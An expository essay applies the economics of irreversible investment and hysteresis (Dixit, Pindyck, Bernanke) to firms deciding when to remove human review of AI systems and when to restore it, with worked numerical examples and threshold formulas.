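# Sunk costs, option value and the slow return of human review after AI automation

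## Removing human review as an investment decision

Human review of an AI system means that people check what the system produces or does and can stop or change it. Reviewers cost money and slow the work down, so a firm whose AI system performs well has a reason to remove them. Removing them requires an outlay that the firm cannot recover, and bringing them back if the decision turns out badly requires another. Economists developed the theory of irreversible investment between 1974 and 1994 to study such decisions, mostly about mines, factories and export markets.

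The theory bears on two open questions about AI. It may help show whether unrecoverable costs make a firm slower or quicker to remove human review, and whether they explain why a firm might continue without review long after the case for removing it has weakened.

### What reviewers do

In the strictest form of human review, the AI system drafts each action, such as a refund, a letter or a software change, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. A firm can also let the system act unwatched and have an inspector later check a sample, say one case in fifty, and correct the mistakes.

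Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, defence, telecoms and government. Human approval at set points before the system acts was the near-universal default, and one retail bank requires it for every AI system. Many of the interviewees expected to loosen this requirement. A consultant on underwater vehicles wanted people in the loop at the start, then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Eighteen volunteers, many of them from large organisations, cannot show how common these practices and expectations are, but the interviews suggest that many firms have yet to decide whether to remove human review.

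A firm makes its *first cut* when it removes human review from a task for the first time. It replaces the reviewers with an *autonomous pipeline*, meaning the software, data connections, controls and redesigned work that let the AI system run without them. Real firms take partial steps, for instance from approving everything to checking samples. The theory allows only two states, with or without human review, so each partial step has to be treated as a smaller switch with smaller costs.

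### What the firm spends once and loses

*Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) defines a sunk cost as money a firm has spent and cannot recover even if it goes out of business. A fixed cost, such as head office salaries, also stays the same however much the firm produces, but it ends when the firm shuts down.

The *build cost*, K, is the sunk part of removing review. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026), a theoretical paper by an investor in AI companies, lists integration, migration, controls, change management and process redesign as parts of a full deployment, but gives no measured amounts. Integration means connecting the AI system to the firm's other software so that it can act without a person transferring its results. Migration is largely data work, and it can be the main obstacle. The banker whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed said that old systems had confined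 his bank's AI projects to limited subsets of its data.

Controls are the automated checks that take over part of the reviewers' job. They are expensive because a firm that wants to restrict a model it does not trust may need duplicate models, separated data and extra software that ties the model's answers to approved documents. K also includes testing. The underwater-vehicle consultant described engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests; the $5 million machine strayed off course after its third obstacle and tripped its emergency stop. The last part of K is severance pay for the departing reviewers.

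The size of K depends a good deal on whether the firm rents its model or builds one. Pindyck points out that airlines have low sunk costs because they can lease their aircraft and end the leases. A firm that rents a model and pays by use is in much the same position, because it spends little on hardware and the fees end when it stops using the model. In Pindyck's numerical example, a firm expects a profit of 11.1 in one period and then, with equal odds, either 44.4 or nothing in the next. It can afford a sunk entry cost of up to 33.3, or 16.7 for each of the two periods. If it instead faces a recurring charge that it can escape in the bad case, it can afford up to 22.2 a period.

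A firm that builds its own model has to buy computers and pay for training. It can resell the computers, but buyers who cannot judge the quality of a used machine offer only an average price. Money spent training a model for the firm's own task is more like money spent on advertising, which the firm cannot resell. A firm that rents a model still has to pay for connections, controls and redesigned jobs. These make up nearly all of its K and are worth little to any other firm.

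### What it takes to bring review back

The *restoration cost*, R, is the one-off cost of reversing the cut. The firm has to find people who understand the task and train them in the work and in how this particular AI system fails. It has to give them a queue of cases, a view of what the system did and why, and a way to pause it. It must also rebuild procedures, because it redesigned the process to run without waiting for a person. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, counted hiring, training and firing costs among the reasons an investment in workers is partly irreversible, and restoring review involves the first two.

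R may also grow over time, as former reviewers leave and the skills of those who stay fade. Most of the people Bosch and colleagues interviewed said their organisations were either letting such skills erode or not managing the problem.

Tewari's model has no counterpart to R because a firm that deploys fully in that model never goes back. An older model of firms that enter and leave a market better fits a decision that can go in both directions.

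### From market entry to human review

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm that can start selling a product, stop, and start again while the product's price changes unpredictably. Starting costs money each time, and stopping can too. Each quantity in his model has a counterpart in human review.

| Firm entering a market | Firm removing human review | Symbol |
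|---|---|---|
| Idle | Has human review | |
| Active | Runs an autonomous pipeline | |
| Price of the product | Yearly saving: wages and delay avoided, less the extra losses from unreviewed errors | S |
| Variable cost | Running cost: the yearly cost of operating the pipeline, including model fees and upkeep | w |
| Entry cost | Build cost | K |
| Exit cost | Restoration cost | R |
| Discount rate | Yearly rate at which the firm values later money below present money | r |
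| Volatility of the price | Volatility of the yearly saving, as a standard deviation per year | sigma |

A sigma of 10% means, roughly, that the saving typically ends a year about a tenth higher or lower than it began.

The weakest row in the table is the one for S. A firm can look up the price of copper, but it has to estimate its losses from unreviewed errors without the reviewers who used to find them. It may therefore learn late that its saving has shrunk, and this delay could happen even without sunk costs. S also includes only the firm's own losses, so it omits harm to customers or bystanders until somebody makes the firm pay for it.

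### The two static thresholds

K is a single payment, while S and w recur every year, so comparing them requires *present value*, which is what a future payment is worth today. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now, because $100 invested at 10% would grow to $110. A payment of $100 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $100 divided by 0.10, or $1,000, because $1,000 earns $100 a year in interest. Pindyck gives the example of a factory that costs $800, earns $100 at once and $100 every year after that, and has no running costs. Its income is worth $1,100 today, so the net gain after the $800 cost is $300.

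Take a firm that has human review and expects today's saving to last forever. Without review it would gain S − w every year, which is worth (S − w)/r now. Removing review pays if that sum exceeds K, in other words if

S > w + rK.

The term rK is the yearly interest on the money that the firm puts into the pipeline.

Now take a firm that has already removed review and whose saving has dropped below the running cost. It loses w − S a year compared with a firm that has reviewers. Ending that loss for good is worth (w − S)/r, and restoring review pays if this exceeds R, which means

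S < w − rR.

These are the *static thresholds* for cutting and restoring human review. Between them, a firm should keep whatever arrangement it already has, with or without reviewers.

An illustrative firm's pipeline costs $1 million a year to run (w = 1, in millions of dollars) and $4 million to build (K = 4), and its discount rate is 2.5%. Interest on the build cost is 0.10 a year, so the static cut threshold is 1.10. If restoring review cost nothing, the firm would bring reviewers back as soon as S fell below 1.00. Each million dollars of restoration cost lowers this threshold by 0.025, so with R = 2 the static restoration threshold is 0.95.

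This is a narrow range. A firm with a sunk cost four times its yearly running cost needs a saving only 10% above that running cost to justify the cut, and a modest decline in the saving would then bring the reviewers back. A higher discount rate widens the range (at 10% the cut threshold would be 1.40), but if slow restoration is common, static arithmetic at ordinary interest rates can explain only a little of it. Neither formula includes volatility, and the omission matters a great deal. A firm that can postpone the cut gains by waiting for news, and this gain is called *option value*. Dixit found that once the price fluctuates, the entry trigger lies above the static figure and the exit trigger below it. The true *cut threshold* (S_H) and *restoration threshold* (S_L) are therefore further apart than 1.10 and 0.95, and economists call the range between them the *hysteresis band*.

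### When conditions change

Suppose the example firm's reviewers cost 1.5 a year and the delays they cause cost another 0.2, while the errors they would have caught cost 0.4. Doing without them would save 1.3 a year, well above the threshold of 1.10, so the firm removes them.

Three kinds of change can undo the case for removing human review. Errors can become more frequent or more expensive, perhaps because customers start to use the system for harder cases. If the losses double to 0.8, S falls to 0.9. A court or a new law can make the firm pay for harm that used to fall on others, and another 0.4 a year in liability has the same effect. Review can also become cheaper. If better software lets a smaller team do it for 1.1 a year, the firm saves less by removing the team, and S is again 0.9, although the AI system is no worse than before.

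When S is 0.9, the firm loses 0.1 a year by running without review, and ending that loss is worth 4. If restoring review costs 2, the firm should bring the reviewers back. If it costs 5, the firm should continue without them until S falls below 0.875.

The law can rule out removing human review, regardless of the yearly saving. One practitioner in the interviews works on defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. He expected that law to change quickly in an active conflict.

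### Money already spent and money to spend again

A firm deciding what to do next should ignore money it has already spent, because that money is gone whatever it decides, but it should count any further money it would have to spend to change course, because that payment still depends on the decision. People often confuse these two costs. Pindyck draws the same line, calling past outlays essentially irrelevant to a firm's ongoing decisions and a "prospective sunk cost" quite relevant.

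The first mistake, letting sunk costs influence the decision, is old and common. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who said that once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, nobody in their right mind would stop a plant. They acknowledge that many people reason this way and that the reasoning seems compelling, but they call it irrational. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*, the researcher Guenzel describes chief executives who let the money they have spent on acquisitions influence their later choices.

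In the example firm, with S at 0.9 and R at 5, two directors might both vote to continue without review. One argues that bringing reviewers back would waste a pipeline that cost 4 million, and the other that it would cost 5 million to end a loss worth 4 million. Only the second argument is valid, because the money already spent on the pipeline doesn't affect the firm's future. If the pipeline had cost 40 million, the first argument would seem ten times stronger, though the choice would be the same. If the old reviewers still worked at the firm and R were only 1, only the second director would change her vote. An outsider who sees only that review has not come back cannot tell which argument the firm acted on, so slow restoration by itself is weak evidence for the theory, and evidence about R is more useful.

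The build cost can still be a legitimate factor in the decision to restore review. If a firm brings back review and the saving later recovers, it will have to pay to build a pipeline again, or at least to repair the old one. The static thresholds leave this out because they are calculated as if today's saving will last forever.

Accounting can lead to the opposite mistake. If the firm's bookkeepers spread the 4 million over ten years, they will record a charge of 0.4 million a year. A manager who adds this to the running cost of 1 million will believe that the pipeline costs 1.4 million a year. If the pipeline saves 1.2 million a year, she will want the reviewers back, although it still saves 0.2 million a year more than it costs to run. Pindyck warns against treating a factory's depreciation as if it were a fixed cost in this way.

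Some economists dispute the rule that past spending is irrelevant. O'Brien and Folta (2009) object that the textbook advice to forget sunk costs leaves out the value of staying in, and argue that a firm should leave only when its expected losses exceed that value. Their argument concerns the future, so it is consistent with the distinction between old spending and repeat spending. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) goes further and argues that in many situations it is rational to let past spending affect a decision, because it carries information, affects reputation or uses up limited money and time. For example, a firm that removed review and spent this year's whole budget on the pipeline may be unable to pay for restoration, even when S has fallen far below the threshold.

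## 1974 to 1986: the value of waiting before a cut that cannot be undone

Under the static thresholds, a firm can only cut its reviewers today or never cut them. A firm whose saving may change can also keep them for a year and decide once it has seen what happens. Between 1974 and 1986, economists worked out the value of being able to wait. Their early models dealt with irreversible decisions, which here means cutting reviewers the firm can never bring back.

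### Wild land and a canal

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop an area of wilderness. They quoted Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated probabilities as certainties. Nobody knows today how much people will value the land later, but people will learn more. A society that preserves the land can still develop it if few people turn out to care about it, but once the land is developed, the wilderness cannot be restored if people turn out to value it. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*, and a planner who leaves it out will develop too readily. Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" in the same year.

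Arrow and Fisher's planner gains by keeping the choice open despite caring only about the average outcome, so the result does not depend on a dislike of risk.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, apply the same reasoning to a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The canal's cost includes the recreation the park would no longer provide. The government can reverse a decision to postpone the canal but not a decision to build it, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, list the premises of the literature that grew from Arrow, Fisher and Henry: the returns are uncertain, the investor cannot recover all the money invested, and the investor can choose when to invest.

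Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies the argument to work done on computers, such as publishing a judge's sentence or executing a trade. Li argues that AI systems designed to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. The error comes from treating the decision as a single calculation made once, since Arrow and Fisher's planner also maximises expected value but counts waiting among the options. Li offers no test, but the examples show a loss that a firm should count when it calculates its yearly saving. A reviewer can hold back an irreversible action until more facts arrive, and a firm without reviewers loses that option in every case.

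### Cutting now or next year

Suppose a firm can remove human review from a task at a build cost of 100. After running costs, it would save 10 this year. From next year on, it would save either 15 or 5 a year forever, with equal probability, depending on how much damage the AI system's errors do. The discount rate is 10%.

If the firm cuts now, it pays 100, saves 10 at once, and can expect to save an average of 10 a year from next year. Those later savings are worth 100 today, so the cut is worth −100 + 10 + 100 = +10 and passes the static test.

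If the firm waits, it spends and saves nothing this year. If the saving turns out to be 15, the firm pays 100 to cut next year and gets 15 immediately plus later savings worth 150, a net gain of 65. If the saving turns out to be 5, cutting would bring in 55 for the same 100, so the firm keeps its reviewers and gains 0. The average of 65 and 0 is 32.5. Because that gain is a year away, it is worth 32.5/1.1 = 29.5 today, which is 19.5 more than cutting now.

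The $800 factory in Pindyck's example has the same structure. Building it at once gains the firm $300, but waiting to see whether the price of its product rises or falls is worth $386. Pindyck counts the lost opportunity to wait as part of the cost of building, which brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the factory's value of $1,100. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. In the review example, the corresponding threshold is a build cost of 64.

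### Why only bad news counts

The gap of 19.5 is the expected saving from avoiding a mistake, minus the net cost of delay. Waiting costs the firm this year's saving of 10 but postpones the payment of 100 by a year, which is worth 9.09, so the net cost of delay is 0.91. Waiting also lets the firm avoid a mistake half the time. The mistake would cost 45 next year, or 40.91 in today's money, and half of that is 20.45. Subtracting 0.91 leaves 19.54.

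Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, proved the general rule behind this arithmetic. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake times the average size of that mistake. The rule does not depend on the size of the good outcome.

| Yearly saving if news is good | Yearly saving if news is bad | Value of cutting now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
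|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| 25 | 5 | 60 | 79.5 | 19.5 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| 15 | 9 | 30 | 29.5 | −0.5 |

Raising the good outcome from 15 to 25 makes the cut six times as valuable but doesn't change the gain from waiting, because a firm that waits will still cut after good news and get the larger saving. The gain from waiting grows if the bad outcome is worse and disappears if it is mild. Maoz calls this result Bernanke's "bad news principle". In *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, he finds that for profits that change continuously, the level that triggers investment can likewise stay the same if only sufficiently high profits change.

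Whether the firm should wait depends on the probability of bad news as well as the size of the possible loss. If a mistake would cost 40.91 and delay costs 0.91, a 2.3% chance of bad news is enough to make waiting the better choice. Such a small chance is enough because this year's saving barely exceeds the interest on the build cost. If the firm could save 30 this year instead of 10, delay would cost 20.91, and the firm should cut at once even if the chance of bad news were 50%.

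For human review, the bad outcome is mostly the damage that errors do after the reviewers have gone, and the value of waiting depends partly on who pays for that damage. In the last row of the table, the yearly saving in the bad case is 9 instead of 5, perhaps because customers absorb 4 a year of the losses. The firm should then cut now, although someone who counted everybody's losses would still wait. A firm that bears little of the harm from its AI system therefore gains little by waiting for bad news.

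Waiting should also end at some point. Bernanke gives the example of an energy-importing country facing a new cartel of exporters. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which earn more if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn more if it lasts. Either type earns something in both cases, while idle money earns nothing. At first the investors doubt that the cartel will survive, so they keep building energy-intensive machines. As it survives, its future becomes harder to predict, and they stop building. Once its survival looks likely enough, they put all the money they have saved into energy-saving machines. A firm that expects a court ruling on its liability for AI errors might likewise wait, then decide soon after the ruling.

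The length of the pause also depends on how much the firm already knows. Bernanke pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, with one marble added for each good or bad outcome. A firm that has seen 2 errors in 20 cases would estimate the error rate at 10%, and one more error would raise that to 14%. After 200 errors in 2,000 cases, another error would hardly change the estimate. Bernanke showed that, at the same estimate, an investor with more marbles should commit more. Reviewers who record their corrections supply this evidence, so the firm learns less from each further month of review. If the supplier replaces the model, though, much of the old evidence no longer applies, and the value of waiting may rise again.

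### A saving that never settles

In the two-date example the firm learns everything within a year, but McDonald and Siegel study an investment whose value never stops changing. They assume the value follows *geometric Brownian motion*, in which it changes by random percentages and past changes do not help to predict later ones. If the yearly saving S follows the same process with no upward or downward trend, their method gives the cut threshold in a few steps.

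If the firm cuts when the saving is S, it receives a stream worth S/r on average. It also pays K once and w every year forever, since it cannot reverse the cut. The cut is worth

S/r − w/r − K.

Let F(S) be the value of still being able to cut. A firm that holds this option receives no income from it until it cuts. The option is worth holding only if its value is expected to grow at the discount rate, which means by rF a year. The saving has no trend, so all of this growth comes from volatility. The curve F bends upwards, because a rise in S adds more to the option's value than an equal fall takes away. The expected yearly gain from this bend is half of sigma squared times S squared times F'', where F'' measures how sharply the curve bends. Hence

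½ sigma² S² F'' = rF.

A function of the form F = A·S^b, with A and b constant, solves this equation if

½ sigma² b(b − 1) = r.

This equation has one positive and one negative solution for b. Only the positive one makes sense, because the option must become worthless as the saving approaches zero.

Two conditions then fix the threshold S_H. At that point the value of the option must equal the value of cutting:

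A·S_H^b = S_H/r − w/r − K.

The two curves must also have the same slope there, because if they met at an angle, the firm could do better by cutting at a slightly different point. Economists call this condition smooth pasting:

b·A·S_H^(b−1) = 1/r.

Multiplying the slope condition by S_H/b shows that the option is worth S_H/(rb) at the threshold. Putting this into the first condition and rearranging gives

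S_H = b/(b − 1) × (w + rK).

The last bracket is the static cut threshold, so volatility only scales it. For the firm with a static threshold of 1.10 and a discount rate of 2.5%, a volatility of 10% gives b = 2.79, a multiple of 1.56 and a threshold of 1.71.

| Volatility of the saving (sigma) | b | Multiple b/(b − 1) | Cut threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 2.79 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
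| 15.8% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.72 | 2.38 | 2.62 |

That firm removed its reviewers when the saving was 1.3, which seemed comfortably above 1.10. By this rule, it should have kept them. Even if the AI system's errors had cost nothing, the saving would have been 1.7, just short of the threshold.

McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that an investor should wait until a project's value is twice its cost when the variance (sigma squared) equals the interest rate and the value has no trend. In the table, this happens at a volatility of 15.8%. They call the values behind this result surprisingly reasonable, and they put the yearly volatility of the stock market at 20%. With variance and interest both at 2%, the multiple falls from 2 to about 1.2 if the investor expects the project's value to shrink by 5% a year. A firm that expects review to become steadily cheaper therefore has less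 reason to wait, provided the cut is worth making at all.

The threshold of 1.71 applies to a firm that can never restore review. A firm that can bring its reviewers back risks less and should cut at a lower saving. The formula also assumes that the saving follows geometric Brownian motion and so never falls below zero, but one disastrous error can cost more than a year of reviewers' wages. Waiting is worthwhile because of the bad outcomes it can avoid, so leaving out the worst of them probably makes the threshold too low. Volatility in the formula also stays constant however long the firm watches, unlike the uncertainty in Bernanke's urn. Part of a firm's uncertainty about its saving comes from not knowing its AI system's error rate, and more data can reduce that part, so a constant sigma may overstate the case for a long wait.

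The choice of discount rate is also partly arbitrary. Pindyck explains that finance theory can supply the rate when investors trade an asset whose price moves with the value of the project, but that no theory determines the correct rate without such an asset. It is hard to think of a traded asset whose price tracks the losses from a firm's unreviewed errors.

The formula also covers only one size of project. Décamps and colleagues consider an investor who can build a small power station or a large one, and can later pay to move up from the small to the large. Dixit had argued in 1993 that the investor could work out a threshold for each project separately and follow the more valuable option. Décamps and colleagues showed that this fails whenever the small project is sometimes worth building. As the price rises, the investor should first be willing to build the small plant, then wait over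 a range of higher prices, and build the large plant only above that range. For a firm with full human review, the small project is checking only a sample of cases, and the large one is removing review altogether. If full removal is close to being worthwhile, the firm may do better to wait, even when the saving already justifies sampling.

### When waiting is worth nothing

McDonald and Siegel note that waiting would have no value if the investor could always recover the cost. The case for waiting also depends on what the firm learns in the meantime and whether it can still cut later.

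Suppose the firm in the two-date example learns nothing by waiting a year and still knows only that the saving averages 10. Cutting then would bring in 110 for 100, a gain of 10 that is worth 9.1 today, less than the 10 from cutting now. Bernanke concludes more generally that uncertainty which will not soon shrink does not affect the decision. A firm that postpones a cut because "AI is uncertain" therefore needs to name something it will learn by waiting.

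While reviewers are still at work, their corrections show how often the AI system errs and on which cases. The corrections show much less about what errors cost once they reach customers, or about how people behave when they know that nobody is checking. Li cites research on spam filtering and fraud detection in which attackers adapt to a system, so its performance falls soon after it goes into service. However long a company waits with reviewers in place, it will not fully learn how attackers would respond.

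The chance to cut may also disappear. Pindyck's examples are a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire, and a rival may act first. If the firm in the two-date example must cut now or never, it should cut, because 10 is better than nothing. If the chance might last until next year, waiting is better when the probability that it lasts is above 34%, since 0.34 × 29.5 is about 10.

McDonald and Siegel handle an opportunity that may vanish at any time by adding its yearly probability of vanishing to the discount rate at which the firm values the option. Suppose there is a 10% probability each year that a new law will require firms that still have reviewers to keep them, but will not affect other firms. The right-hand side of the equation for b then rises from 2.5% to 12.5%, which raises b to 5.5 and lowers the threshold from 1.71 to 1.34. Even with this substantial risk, the threshold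 stays well above the static 1.10.

Uncertainty may also encourage investment when firms learn by doing, as Bernanke mentions in closing. Pindyck describes a 1981 model by Roberts and Weitzman in which only investing yields information. He illustrates it with a factory that a firm can build only this year, for $1,200, and whose expected income is worth $1,100. The project looks like a loss, but if $50 of research would reveal whether the product's price will rise or fall, the firm should pay for the research and build only if the price will rise. On Pindyck's numbers, the research and the factory together are worth $150.

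Removing human review may be the only way to find out how an AI system performs without it, but a firm that permanently removes all its reviewers has no decision left in which to use what it learns. If a firm has twenty similar tasks, each with the figures from the two-date example, removing review from one might reveal within a year what the saving would be on all of them. In that case, removing review from all twenty now is worth 200. Removing it from one now and deciding about the other nineteen next year is worth 10 + 19 × 29.5, or about 571. The firm should make the first cut immediately, even if that cut would lose money on its own, and wait with the rest. A small trial that the firm can end serves the same purpose at less risk.

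## 1985 to 1994: why review returns later than it left

Most firms can pay to restore human review, so they should cut it before the yearly saving reaches 1.71, the threshold for an irreversible cut. After the cut, a firm must also decide how far the saving has to fall before it is worth paying to bring the reviewers back, which depends on how likely it is to want them gone again. Economists learned to solve the two decisions together in the second half of the 1980s.

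### A mine that can close and reopen

The owner of a copper mine can stop digging when the price of copper falls below the cost of extracting it, and start again when the price recovers. Brennan and Schwartz (1985), in *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments*, worked out the value of such a mine. Closing and reopening it both cost money, and a closed mine needs maintenance. An owner who closed on every dip and reopened on every recovery would spend heavily on switching. So it makes sense to keep digging at a loss for a while, and to leave a closed mine shut for a while after the price has recovered.

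The value of an open mine therefore includes the option to close it, and the value of a closed mine includes the option to reopen it. The two values must be calculated together, because an owner who uses one option acquires the other. Both values also depend on how much ore is left. *Re-evaluating natural resource investments under uncertainty* recounts how Brennan and Schwartz let one price vary at random and solved the problem approximately with finite differences, which compute the value step by step over a grid.

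The open mine corresponds to a firm that runs its autonomous pipeline without reviewers. A pipeline has no ore to run out, so the firm's choice does not depend on remaining reserves. Dixit's 1989 model of market entry also leaves out reserves and is simple enough to write down in full.

### Two options that depend on each other

Let F(S) be the value of a firm that has human reviewers and the option to cut them, and G(S) the value of a firm that has no reviewers but has the option to restore them. Both values are measured relative to a firm that must keep its reviewers forever, so F is the value of the option to cut.

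F has the same form as it does for a firm that can never reverse the cut. If the saving has no upward or downward trend,

F(S) = A·S^b,

where A is a constant and b is the positive solution of ½ sigma² b(b − 1) = r. The same equation has a negative solution, which always equals 1 − b. It describes an option that is worth a great deal when the saving is low and almost nothing when the saving is high, which is true of the option to restore review. The value of a firm without review is therefore

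G(S) = S/r − w/r + B·S^(1−b),

where B is another constant. The first two terms give the value of running without review forever, and the last term adds the value of being able to stop.

This leaves four unknowns: A, B, the cut threshold S_H and the restoration threshold S_L. Two conditions apply at each threshold, which makes four equations.

The first condition, *value matching*, is a matter of bookkeeping. When the firm cuts, it gives up F, pays K and receives G, so at S_H the value it gives up must equal the value it receives less the cost. When it restores review, it gives up G, pays R and receives F:

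A·S_H^b = S_H/r − w/r + B·S_H^(1−b) − K

S_L/r − w/r + B·S_L^(1−b) = A·S_L^b − R

The other condition is smooth pasting, which now applies at both thresholds, so F and G must have the same slope at each:

b·A·S_H^(b−1) = 1/r − (b − 1)·B·S_H^(−b)

b·A·S_L^(b−1) = 1/r − (b − 1)·B·S_L^(−b)

No formula gives the two thresholds directly, but a computer can find them quickly, and anyone can check the answer by substituting it into the equations.

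### Why the thresholds move apart

Even without solving the equations, it is possible to see that S_H must lie above the static cut threshold and S_L below the static restoration threshold. Let D(S) be the difference G(S) − F(S), which is what the firm gains by being without reviewers. A year's interest on D has to equal what the firm earns this year by having no reviewers, plus the amount by which it expects D to change:

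r·D = (S − w) + ½ sigma² S² D''.

D equals −R at S_L and K at S_H (value matching), and its curve is flat at both points (smooth pasting). D rises from −R to K between them, so the curve bends upwards just above S_L and downwards just below S_H.

Where the curve of D against S bends downwards, random movement in S lowers D on average, because a fall in S reduces D by more than an equal rise increases it. The curve bends this way at S_H, so this year's earnings must cover the expected fall in D as well as the interest on the build cost, and S_H − w must exceed rK. At S_L the curve bends upwards and the firm expects D to grow, so it will accept a loss greater than the interest on the restoration cost, and w − S_L must exceed rR.

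This holds for any volatility above zero. When volatility is zero, the last term disappears, leaving the static thresholds w + rK and w − rR.

### Dixit's figures

Dixit's main example uses the same figures as the illustrative firm: a running cost of 1, a build cost of 4, a discount rate of 2.5% and a volatility of 10%. He assumed that leaving the market cost nothing, so R = 0. The firm should cut review at 1.47 and restore it at 0.77, compared with static thresholds of 1.10 and 1.00.

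To four decimal places, the threshold for cutting review is 1.4667 and the threshold for restoring it is 0.7657. The equations give A = 6.36 and B = 7.68. At the cut threshold, running without review forever is worth 0.4667/0.025, or 18.67. The option to restore review adds 3.87, for a total of 22.54. Subtracting the build cost of 4 leaves 18.54, which equals the value of the option that the firm gives up by cutting.

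At the restoration threshold, running without review forever would lose 9.37, but the option to restore is worth 12.39, so the firm's value is 3.02. A firm that has reviewers at the same saving holds an option to cut again, which is also worth 3.02. Restoring costs nothing in this example, yet the firm waits until it is losing 0.23 a year because it would have to pay the build cost of 4 again if the saving recovered.

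Bringing review back usually does cost something. The same equations, with only R changed, give these thresholds:

| Restoration cost (R) | Static restoration threshold | Cut threshold (S_H) | Restoration threshold (S_L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.56 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 0.52 |
| 40 or more | none | 1.71 | none |

A restoration cost R of 4 raises the cut threshold by 6% and lowers the restoration threshold by 15%. The effect on restoration is larger because the firm pays R when it restores review, whereas when it cuts review, it may not pay R for many years, if ever. At a restoration cost of 40, the firm never brings review back, because the most it can lose by running the pipeline forever is 1 a year, which is worth 40 today. Its cut threshold is then the same as for a firm that cannot reverse the cut.

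The illustrative firm removed its reviewers when the saving was 1.3. If restoring review costs 2, it should have kept them until the saving reached 1.52. Suppose the saving has since dropped to 0.9. The firm now loses 0.1 a year without review, but it should still wait to restore it. Running without review forever is worth −4, and the option to restore it adds 7.83, for a total of 3.83. Restoring review now costs 2 and brings an option to cut it again worth 4.60, for a total of 2.60. Continuing without review is therefore better by 1.23. A static comparison leaves out both options and favours restoring review, because spending 2 avoids a loss of 4.

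*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) used this reasoning to explain behaviour that seems to contradict the textbooks. Firms do not invest as soon as the price rises above their long-run average cost, and they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. A firm that correctly values its options would do both because of the gap between its thresholds for investing and closing, so neither behaviour need be the result of timid or stubborn managers.

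*Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) counts severance pay among the costs of leaving a market, because the firm it describes dismisses people when it leaves. A firm that removes human review dismisses people when it starts running its pipeline, so severance pay belongs in K. Higher severance pay would delay the first cut. It would also delay the return of review, because a firm that brought reviewers back might have to pay severance again at the next cut.

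### Small costs and wide bands

Dixit's most surprising result is that even a small build cost keeps the entry and exit triggers well apart. When he reduced the build cost by 90%, from 4 to 0.4, the band between the triggers narrowed only from 0.70 to 0.30. At the lower build cost, the entry trigger was still 15% above the firm's full cost and the exit trigger 13% below its running cost, so the firm should cut review at about 1.17 and restore it at about 0.87.

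There is an approximate formula for the width when the costs of switching are small. Near the point where the saving equals the running cost, D is small, so the interest on it hardly matters. Ignoring that interest and solving the equation for D gives

S_H − S_L ≈ [6 sigma² w² (K + R)]^(1/3).

For Dixit's smaller build cost this gives 0.29, close to the exact 0.30. Because of the cube root, even small costs matter. If the two costs together came to only $1,000 for a pipeline that costs $1 million a year to run, the band would still be about $39,000 wide, compared with a static range of $25.

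A firm whose saving is 1% below its running cost loses only $10,000 a year, and the saving may well recover within months, so even a trivial fee is enough to justify waiting. As the saving falls further, the annual loss grows and a quick recovery becomes less likely, so the firm eventually stops waiting.

The static range is proportional to the discount rate, but the approximate formula for the hysteresis band does not include that rate. Low interest rates therefore shrink the static range almost to nothing but leave most of the hysteresis band in place.

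### How long review stays away

How long a firm takes to cross the band depends on both the band's width and how fast the saving moves, and the model gives an average.

A saving with no trend has the same average in every future year, but its typical path drifts downwards. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting amount. Over a year, the logarithm of the saving falls by half of sigma squared on average. A firm that cuts at S_H and restores at S_L therefore goes without review for an average of

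ln(S_H/S_L) / (½ sigma²) years.

In Dixit's example this comes to 130 years. Only about 5% of such firms would restore review within ten years, and half would take more than fifty. Most firms do not last that long, so in practice the cut is permanent.

A volatility of 10% may be too low for human review. The saving is the wages and delay avoided minus the losses from errors, so a moderate shift in either can change it a lot. When the example firm's error losses doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, its saving fell by 31%. Suppose instead that volatility is 40%, the discount rate is 8%, and building the pipeline and restoring review cost 1 each. The static thresholds are then 1.08 and 0.92, but the firm should cut review only when the saving rises to about 2.0 and restore it only when the saving falls to about 0.55.

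| | Static thresholds | Thresholds with option value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and restore at | 1.08 and 0.92 | 2.0 and 0.55 |
| Average time without review | 2 years | 16 years |
| Chance of restoring within 5 years | 92% | 27% |

The average of 16 years includes some firms that stay without review for many decades. Half of them restore it within about nine years.

For much of those 16 years the saving exceeds the running cost, so a firm without reviewers is better off without them. Option value delays their return by the time the saving takes to fall from 0.92, the static restoration threshold, to 0.55, which is six or seven years on average. In Dixit's example, the corresponding fall from 1.00 to 0.77 takes an average of 53 years.

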